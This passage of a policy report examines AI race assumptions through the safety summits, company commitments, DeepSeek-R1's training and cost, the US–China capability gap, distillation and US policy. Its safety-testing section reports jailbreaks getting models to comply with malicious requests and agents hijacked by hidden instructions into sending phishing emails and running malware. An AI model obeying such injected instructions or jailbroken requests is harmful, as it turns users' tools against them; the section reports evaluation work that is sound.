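The 18 per cent score does not measure how much of the Seoul promise a typical company kept, because Stelling and colleagues compared a two-year-old practice with industries that have managed danger for decades, and graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. The peer ceiling of 54 per cent is more useful here because some company had already adopted each practice behind it. A typical company could therefore have tripled its score by copying its rivals, which suggests that any race to the top had not got very far.

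The weak points also matter for the pause commitment. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that several measured their own risk against that of competitors. That last finding is closer to the evidence the second assumption needs.

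*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did a similar exercise for an earlier set of pledges, scoring sixteen companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Companies that signed in the first round generally did better than those in the second, although both had more than 15 months to comply. One explanation in the study is that the first group's existing practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a good score may mean only that a company had to change little to keep its promises, which leaves the second assumption untested.

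These results fit poorly with a simple version of the first assumption, that the fiercest competition produces the least safety. The leading companies fulfilled more of their commitments than companies further behind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this, since its follower takes fewer precautions than its leader. But smaller companies have fewer people to write a framework, and some had no model that clearly counted as frontier AI. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

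The Seoul promise has also gained some legal backing. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires a framework. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Even so, two large jurisdictions have taken up the idea from Bletchley that voluntary commitments would one day need a legal footing, and they have done so without an international agreement.

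### The Paris statement

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Laura Caroli interpreted "action" to mean AI adoption.

The change of subject shows in the closing text, which the French presidency released as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

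| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Paris statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Dangers of the most capable models | Access to AI, growth, jobs and energy |
| Catastrophic harm | Signatories accept that it is possible | No mention |
| Frontier developers | Particularly strong responsibility for safety | No mention |
| Next steps | Shared research on risks, national policies | A platform for public-interest AI, observatories on jobs and energy |
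| Countries signing | 28 | 58 |
| China | Signed | Signed |
| United States | Signed | Refused |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Refused |

The word "safe" appears in the Paris statement in a list of adjectives alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". In one short paragraph, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promised further work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not return to the gates, government testing during training or the legal footing for voluntary promises, all of which participants at Bletchley had left for later summits.

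They did take up several concerns that Bletchley had treated as secondary. They wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, study how AI affects jobs, measure its energy use and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded the public-interest platform, which would help pay for data, computing power and audits.

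The French presidency explained in a footnote that the statement covered only civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. Governments had therefore kept military AI out of the process from the start, so even a successful summit would not have affected the military race that Hendrycks and colleagues had described. They had used a choice between autonomous weapons and defeat in war to show how a race between states could become deadly.

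### Who refused, and why

The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada contains 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It includes 22 of the 28 countries from Bletchley. The United States and Britain are missing, as are Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye, whose reasons we cannot infer from their absence alone.

Twycross (2025), a minister, explained Britain's reasons for not signing the Paris statement in a written reply to a House of Lords question. The government agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but it thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Many people at the time suspected that Britain was following Washington. A spokesman for the prime minister told reporters,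 "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. He also said that the text did not reflect British policy on opportunity, an objection that differs from those in Twycross's reply and is harder to interpret.

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS presented the new name as a sign that the idea of safety was losing ground. The name also fits Britain's stated reason for not signing the summit statement, which was that it did too little about security. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still described loss of control over advanced AI as a catastrophe to avoid at all costs. The narrower name alone is therefore weak evidence that Britain was cutting corners on safety.

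The American reasons are known mostly from press reports. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts a report in *The Times* during the summit that American officials had insisted on a text that left out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. If that report is right, the Americans succeeded only on existential risk, since the final statement refers to the United Nations several times and has "sustainable" in its title. None of these reported objections has much to do with falling behind China.

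Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller account of American policy in his speech, which he opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four main points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI should be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

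Vance also observed in the speech that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules were often those that already led the market, and he thought governments should ask whom such rules would benefit. That is a reasonable question whatever one thinks of his policy, and the British discussion paper had also raised concerns about the power of a few dominant firms. He warned other countries against authoritarian governments that export cheap, subsidised technology and use it to infiltrate their partners' information systems, and he promised to close adversaries' paths to AI capabilities. Vance did not name China in this passage, but the reference was almost certainly clear to his listeners, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American technology shares. Near the end he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but he did not say which ones remained.

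Europeans talked about competition too. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France and told the summit, "We're in the race", according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for European AI, with €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion added by the Commission. She described global leadership in AI as "up for grabs". She promised to cut red tape, but also said that AI had to be safe and needed people's confidence. Macron agreed on both points.

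### Abandoned, corrected or moved elsewhere

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers of the Paris summit had "excised" the discussion of risk. Researchers presented work on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, the new International AI Safety Report was given a back room, and an opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement. According to CSIS, companies that had promised frameworks by the Paris deadline presented new products on the main stage but not the frameworks.

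Others welcomed the change. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation. Bletchley had also had a different kind of critic from the beginning. Civil society groups there had asked governments to put established harms to people's rights and daily lives first, as Axios reported, and medium-sized technology companies had complained that only those with the largest models were invited. On this view, Paris corrected a narrow agenda by including more of the countries that will be affected by AI without building it, and by adding jobs, energy and market power to the programme.

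The correction was only partial, however. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that the discussion of present-day harms was muted as well, and CSIS found few concrete actions to support the statement's goals. Bletchley's critics could have claimed a clear success if the French hosts had traded attention to catastrophic risks for firm rules on bias or employment, but the summit produced a platform and some observatories instead.

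There is better evidence that technical work moved elsewhere. Bengio and more than a hundred contributors published the first full International AI Safety Report a week before the summit. Some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with frontier AI, particularly the loss of human control, and Chinese experts attended and called for cooperation. In response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, China also announced a body that works differently from the British and American institutes. Those two institutes continued to work together on testing models.

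Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI safety might make more progress outside the big summits. He argued that meetings covering every topic produce weak compromises, while a small channel for security experts would require less of the United States and be more likely to win its support. He suggested starting with threats from criminals and other non-state groups, because the United States and China both have far more computer systems to defend than any such group, and neither wants such groups to obtain its models. The two governments opened a direct dialogue on AI in 2026.

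Technical cooperation of this kind is valuable, but it cannot replace what participants at Bletchley had discussed. Every government can learn of a danger from a scientific report, but a developer that reads it still has to decide whether to delay a model when its rivals may not.

### New Delhi

European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for Paris to be the last summit, because the summits had achieved so little, and for governments to concentrate on existing bodies such as those at the United Nations. India still held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

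The Indian hosts kept the agenda as broad as it had been in Paris. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, science, social inclusion and access to computing power. The second International AI Safety Report appeared the same month, so the scientific work begun at Bletchley had continued through three changes of host. This time the United States endorsed the closing declaration, as did China and Britain. The declaration was general and voluntary, and it set no shared limits on frontier AI.

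### Why the summits turned

Donald Trump's re-election and the release of DeepSeek-R1, the two events people most often blame for France's decision to change the summit's subject, cannot explain it because both came later. The UK government was already calling the French meeting the AI Action Summit in May 2024, in its press release announcing the Seoul commitments.

Macron's aims explain more. He wanted to present France as Europe's leader in AI and to attract investment, and a large, optimistic summit suited both aims better than a meeting of officials about bioweapons. He said himself that these aims were competitive, but competing for investment is not in itself a race to the bottom. No French or European leader cited a rival's carelessness as a reason to drop joint safety rules.

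A change of government explains most of the American shift. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul while restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so rivalry with China was compatible with signing declarations about safety. Trump's administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit with a different view of regulation and international bodies. Vance spoke of a contest that America had to win, which is some evidence of race pressure, but he spent more of his speech on European regulation, free speech and established companies than on foreign adversaries. The same administration later endorsed a text in New Delhi that China had accepted, which also counts against the idea that fear of China kept the United States from signing in Paris.

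The G7, a group of seven large democracies, moved in the same direction, so a French host and an American election do not fully explain the shift. In 2023, under Japanese leadership, the G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. In June 2025, with Canada as host, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that was mainly about helping businesses and governments adopt the technology. The United States is a member, so its new government may have influenced the 2025 statement too. But leaders of several countries evidently thought they had more to lose by missing out on AI than by regulating it too little.

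### Did cooperation between states stay thin?

Governments cooperated little, as the fourth assumption predicted. After four summits, the United States and China had not accepted any common limit that either could verify. Twenty-eight governments had acknowledged in 2023 that catastrophe was possible, but the measures some of them discussed during the week of the Bletchley summit never reached a negotiating text. Companies made the main commitments and wrote their own thresholds. The governments that later made those commitments legally binding did so separately.

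Assumption 4 also says that cooperation should be thin because governments will refuse or abandon joint limits on account of a rival. The summits support this explanation less well. In Paris the rival signed and the United States did not, though the text would have limited neither of them. The more important failure came earlier and drew less attention, when nobody brought back the proposals from Bletchley. Race pressure may have discouraged governments from trying, but the summit records do not show this, and the host's aims and the American election explain most of what the records do show. The evidence for the cooperation half of assumption 4 is therefore mixed, since cooperation was thin as predicted but rivalry was at most one of several causes.

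## DeepSeek-R1 and the size of the American lead

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but kept its method secret. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States and that open models had caught up with closed ones.

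If they were right, that casts doubt on assumption 5, that the frontier stays with a few firms unless much cheaper methods appear. The size of the lead also matters in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a leader takes fewer precautions as a rival gets close.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict text from web pages and e-books. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it needs much less computing power than its size suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage, in which DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The company then applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

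For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. An automatic check rewarded an answer for being correct and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, so the problems have to be hard enough that it sometimes fails but not so hard that it always does. The usual algorithm trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to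 predict rewards. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saved the computation needed for a second model.

Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, during which it produced more than five million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own reasoning, although nobody had shown it how during this stage.

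This version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then on more problems with checkable answers, then on a larger set of examples that included ordinary writing. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests responses to everyday requests, it scored 87.6 against R1-Zero's 24.7.

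The method works only where a reliable check exists. Guo and colleagues could not build one for writing. R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering because software tests take a long time to run.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost of about $6 million that most accounts gave for R1 was actually an estimate for V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 per hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and trial runs.

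The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives a cost of $294,000, at the same $2 an hour, for the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Adding the cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over those hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is well within an H800's capacity. OpenAI did not itemise the $100 million or more that it spent on GPT-4, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but by Epoch's estimates V3 took about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.

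Three American security agencies raised another objection in a September 2026 advisory, arguing that the $5.6 million excludes the value of data that DeepSeek took from American models (described in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). DeepSeek had disclosed other exclusions from its figure, but not this one. Readers made the larger mistake by comparing the price of one training run with American companies' whole budgets.

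### The market's reaction and the developers' reaction

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in value. This was the biggest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* recounts that DeepSeek's app had risen to the top of Apple's App Store and that investors worried American AI companies were overvalued. The V3 report, with its cost figure, had been public for a month, so investors were reacting at least partly to the sudden attention.

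Much of the immediate response to R1 consisted of public statements. The investor Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the clearest statement about release plans when he wrote on 27 January that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would be ready in a couple of weeks. The release kept to that schedule, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI cut its testing short because of DeepSeek. We also can't infer from one release date whether OpenAI or its rivals later gave their safety teams less time, which would have to be true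 for assumption 1 to hold.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI began as an AI safety institute, and the plan added assessing the competition to its work.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

Investors who sold Nvidia assumed that cheaper training would reduce developers' need for chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain why it may not. They first circulated their model in November 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 was released.

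"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. It rises as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford any given level of performance (the access effect). It also gives every developer, including the richest, more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

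Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a model and a follower spends $10 million, and efficiency then rises tenfold. The follower can now build what the leader had before, but the leader can spend another $100 million to build what would previously have cost $1 billion, so the ratio between them is still ten to one.

The delay depends on how quickly efficiency improves. One study that Pilz and colleagues cite found that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 30 months behind. Chinese developers have stayed much closer than that, so either efficiency has improved faster in language models or the model's simplifying assumptions don't hold.

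Pilz and colleagues assume that developers' budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. Some of these assumptions clearly fail. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which would widen the gap. The gap would narrow if followers could learn from the leader's models. A country's total chip supply can also be a misleading guide to how good its best model will be. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, so a country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them on one very good model.

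Pilz and colleagues also describe a performance ceiling. Once a task is nearly solved, extra compute helps the leader little, and followers catch up. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved can therefore make a follower look closer to the leader than it is on harder tasks.

### Was R1 a break from the trend?

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview, at the short end of that range.

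| Released | Model | Country | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | United States | 134.1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 139.3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | United States | 146.8 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | China | 145.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | United States | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 154.0 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 144.6 |

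The best American score rose from about 147 to 154 between July and December 2025, while the best Chinese scores stayed at about 145, so R1 does not appear to have begun a steady convergence. Each score has an uncertainty of several points, so the ranking of the Chinese models means little, but the American rise is too large to dismiss.

R1 was more unusual in how little compute it needed. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI announced four weeks later, used roughly 90 times as much by Epoch's estimate and scored 138.7, almost the same as R1. Epoch tested a version of Grok 3 that answers without long reasoning, so the comparison mostly shows the value of reasoning training. OpenAI already had that technique, and other American developers soon combined it with their larger models. DeepSeek's recipe was new to the public, and the companies with the most chips could use it too, which is an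 example of the performance effect.

### Tests of safety

In DeepSeek's own assessment, Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. They rated R1 higher when combined with the "risk control system" that DeepSeek uses in its own service, but people who download the weights don't have to install that system. They also warned that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, could make R1 produce plans for explosives, and that others could remove its protections with further training.

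In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1 from May 2025, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

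The commerce secretary introduced the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates", so it served a political purpose as well as a technical one. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using its online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are available only as services, so some of the difference may come from filters that their developers add. Still, many businesses and attackers use downloaded weights, and filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94 and 8 per cent.

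Not all Chinese models have weak safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. It held out longer against tailored attacks than other open models did, but not as long as closed American ones. However, it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build working software exploits without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI also noted that users who run an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

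The 2025 results fit the race model's prediction that the follower will be less careful, but they would also fit a young company with few safety staff. GLM-5.2 is harder to explain as the product of a simple race to the bottom, because Z.ai was competing hard and still produced a more robust model than other Chinese developers had.

### The gap in 2026

Most published estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so an estimate can change by months depending on who released one last.

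CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from school examinations to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark task. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

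On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, by contrast, V4 was level with American models only two months old. Nearly all the disagreement is about which tests to use. In mathematics, where the best models are close to a perfect score, V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every test. On a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. These results closely resemble the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues described. Developers may also tune their models, deliberately or not, to well-known public tests.

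The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap while CAISI reported a widening one. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. In July it also reported a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, which it found similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to one released four months earlier. CAISI would be unlikely to have published that finding if it wanted only to belittle Chinese AI.

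Britain's AI Security Institute also found open models catching up. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 the institute estimated leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimates are based on tests of hacking skills, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, so they may not hold for AI in general.

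The lowest estimate comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which described the gap as "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026. A percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of the lead in time, because a small difference can represent many months of work if scores rise slowly near the top of a scale.

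In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reviewed the evidence and estimated the American lead at six to seven months. It suggested adding about two months because American companies often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, some private | About 8 months |
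| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, same approach | About 6 months; 4 in hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open models on hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Difference in scores | 2.7% |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Review of several estimates | 6–7 months, or 8–9 with unreleased models |

Estimates of the American lead in months agree with one another more than the headlines about them did. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, and newspapers again reported that China was catching up. By September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model scored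 47 on that index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and that the gap might grow to nine months.

### How much of the progress is borrowed

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to make small versions of R1. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model without permission. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had traced over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

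American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, which involve a lot of trial and error. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the finished answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

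There is some evidence that the original R1 borrowed from American models, but it is limited. In their advisory, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek of using American models to train both V3 and R1. But most of the models they list as targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after January 2025 (see SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*), so they could have helped later versions but not the original R1. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not included these deliberately. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers and did not require an American model to imitate. China's government denies the wider accusations and says that American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

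The most explicit estimate for Chinese AI as a whole comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose calculation ChinaTalk describes. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how performance has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk also counts other kinds of borrowing, such as stealing secrets and buying training data once it becomes cheap, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

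The estimate of six and a half months is much less certain than the measured gap. It relies on sparse evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with small models, and could easily include the effects of other advantages, such as concentrating scarce chips on a few models or using them more efficiently. ChinaTalk argues that efficiency probably explains little, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and also learn from Chinese discoveries. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical of distillation's importance, calling the effect of the campaigns Anthropic first disclosed very mixed. Anthropic, which would gain commercially from restrictions, has argued that ending distillation and closing loopholes in export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

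A better test of how much distillation helps Chinese companies may be under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. If distillation saves Chinese companies half a year, the American lead should widen noticeably during 2027. The result will be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies are also losing access to rented American chips, and distillers can still see what a model does when it writes software, even if its reasoning is hidden.

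Some Chinese executives see a disadvantage in copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make overtaking difficult.

### Did open models catch up?

Open models did not catch up in any lasting way, which supports the main part of assumption 5. R1 matched the best American system on one measure in early 2025, and Kimi K3 led a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026, but American companies were clearly ahead again within months. This also fits the Government Office for Science's bolder claim about how quickly leading companies would respond to open-source advances. Three of the four companies whose models had overtaken Kimi K3 by September 2026 were on the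 British government's list of frontier developers in 2023. The reason officials gave, the cost of compute, still seems to be the main one.

The much cheaper methods that assumption 5 allowed for did appear, and they let several Chinese companies stay within about half a year of the frontier with a fraction of the compute. These methods did not close the gap, because the leaders could use them too and the followers probably stayed close partly through access to the leaders' own models. Assumption 5 therefore holds, but it is less reassuring than it seemed in 2023. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model can now be expected four to eight months later in a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

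In December 2026, Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people were "still living in the DeepSeek shock" of January 2025, although evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones.

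## United States policy after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked the main federal rules on frontier AI. His administration later described AI as a race that America had to win, and it tried to stop individual states from regulating the technology. Many writers had feared in 2023 that governments would behave like this. But the administration also agreed to let China buy advanced chips, which we would not expect from a government afraid of losing its lead.

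| Measure | Main content | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Developers must report on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | Makes American "dominance" in AI the aim of policy | In force |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommends deregulation, data centres, exports and testing | Partly carried out |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits against states, loss of some broadband money | In force, with no state law struck down |
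| Chip export rule, January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of some advanced chips for China | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | In use, with the testing framework unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | National rules for frontier developers in place of some state rules | A bill, under revision |

### Biden's order and its repeal

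Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Companies training the most powerful models, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour.

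This duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch's estimates, that is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3, so Biden's officials were mainly thinking of the next generation of models. Developers had to report their results, but the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). According to CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to identify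 agency actions under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind them. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

In the January order, Trump wrote about free markets, barriers to innovation, and AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention China or a race. The DeepSeek shock could not have caused the repeal, because investors did not panic about R1 until a week later. An older rivalry with China may have influenced Trump, but his stated reasons were mostly about regulation and domestic politics.

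### The Action Plan

Six months later, the race became the official justification for US policy. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" and had to win it as it had won the space race. They thought that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. They therefore wanted the United States to have the best model and other countries to use American chips, models and applications.

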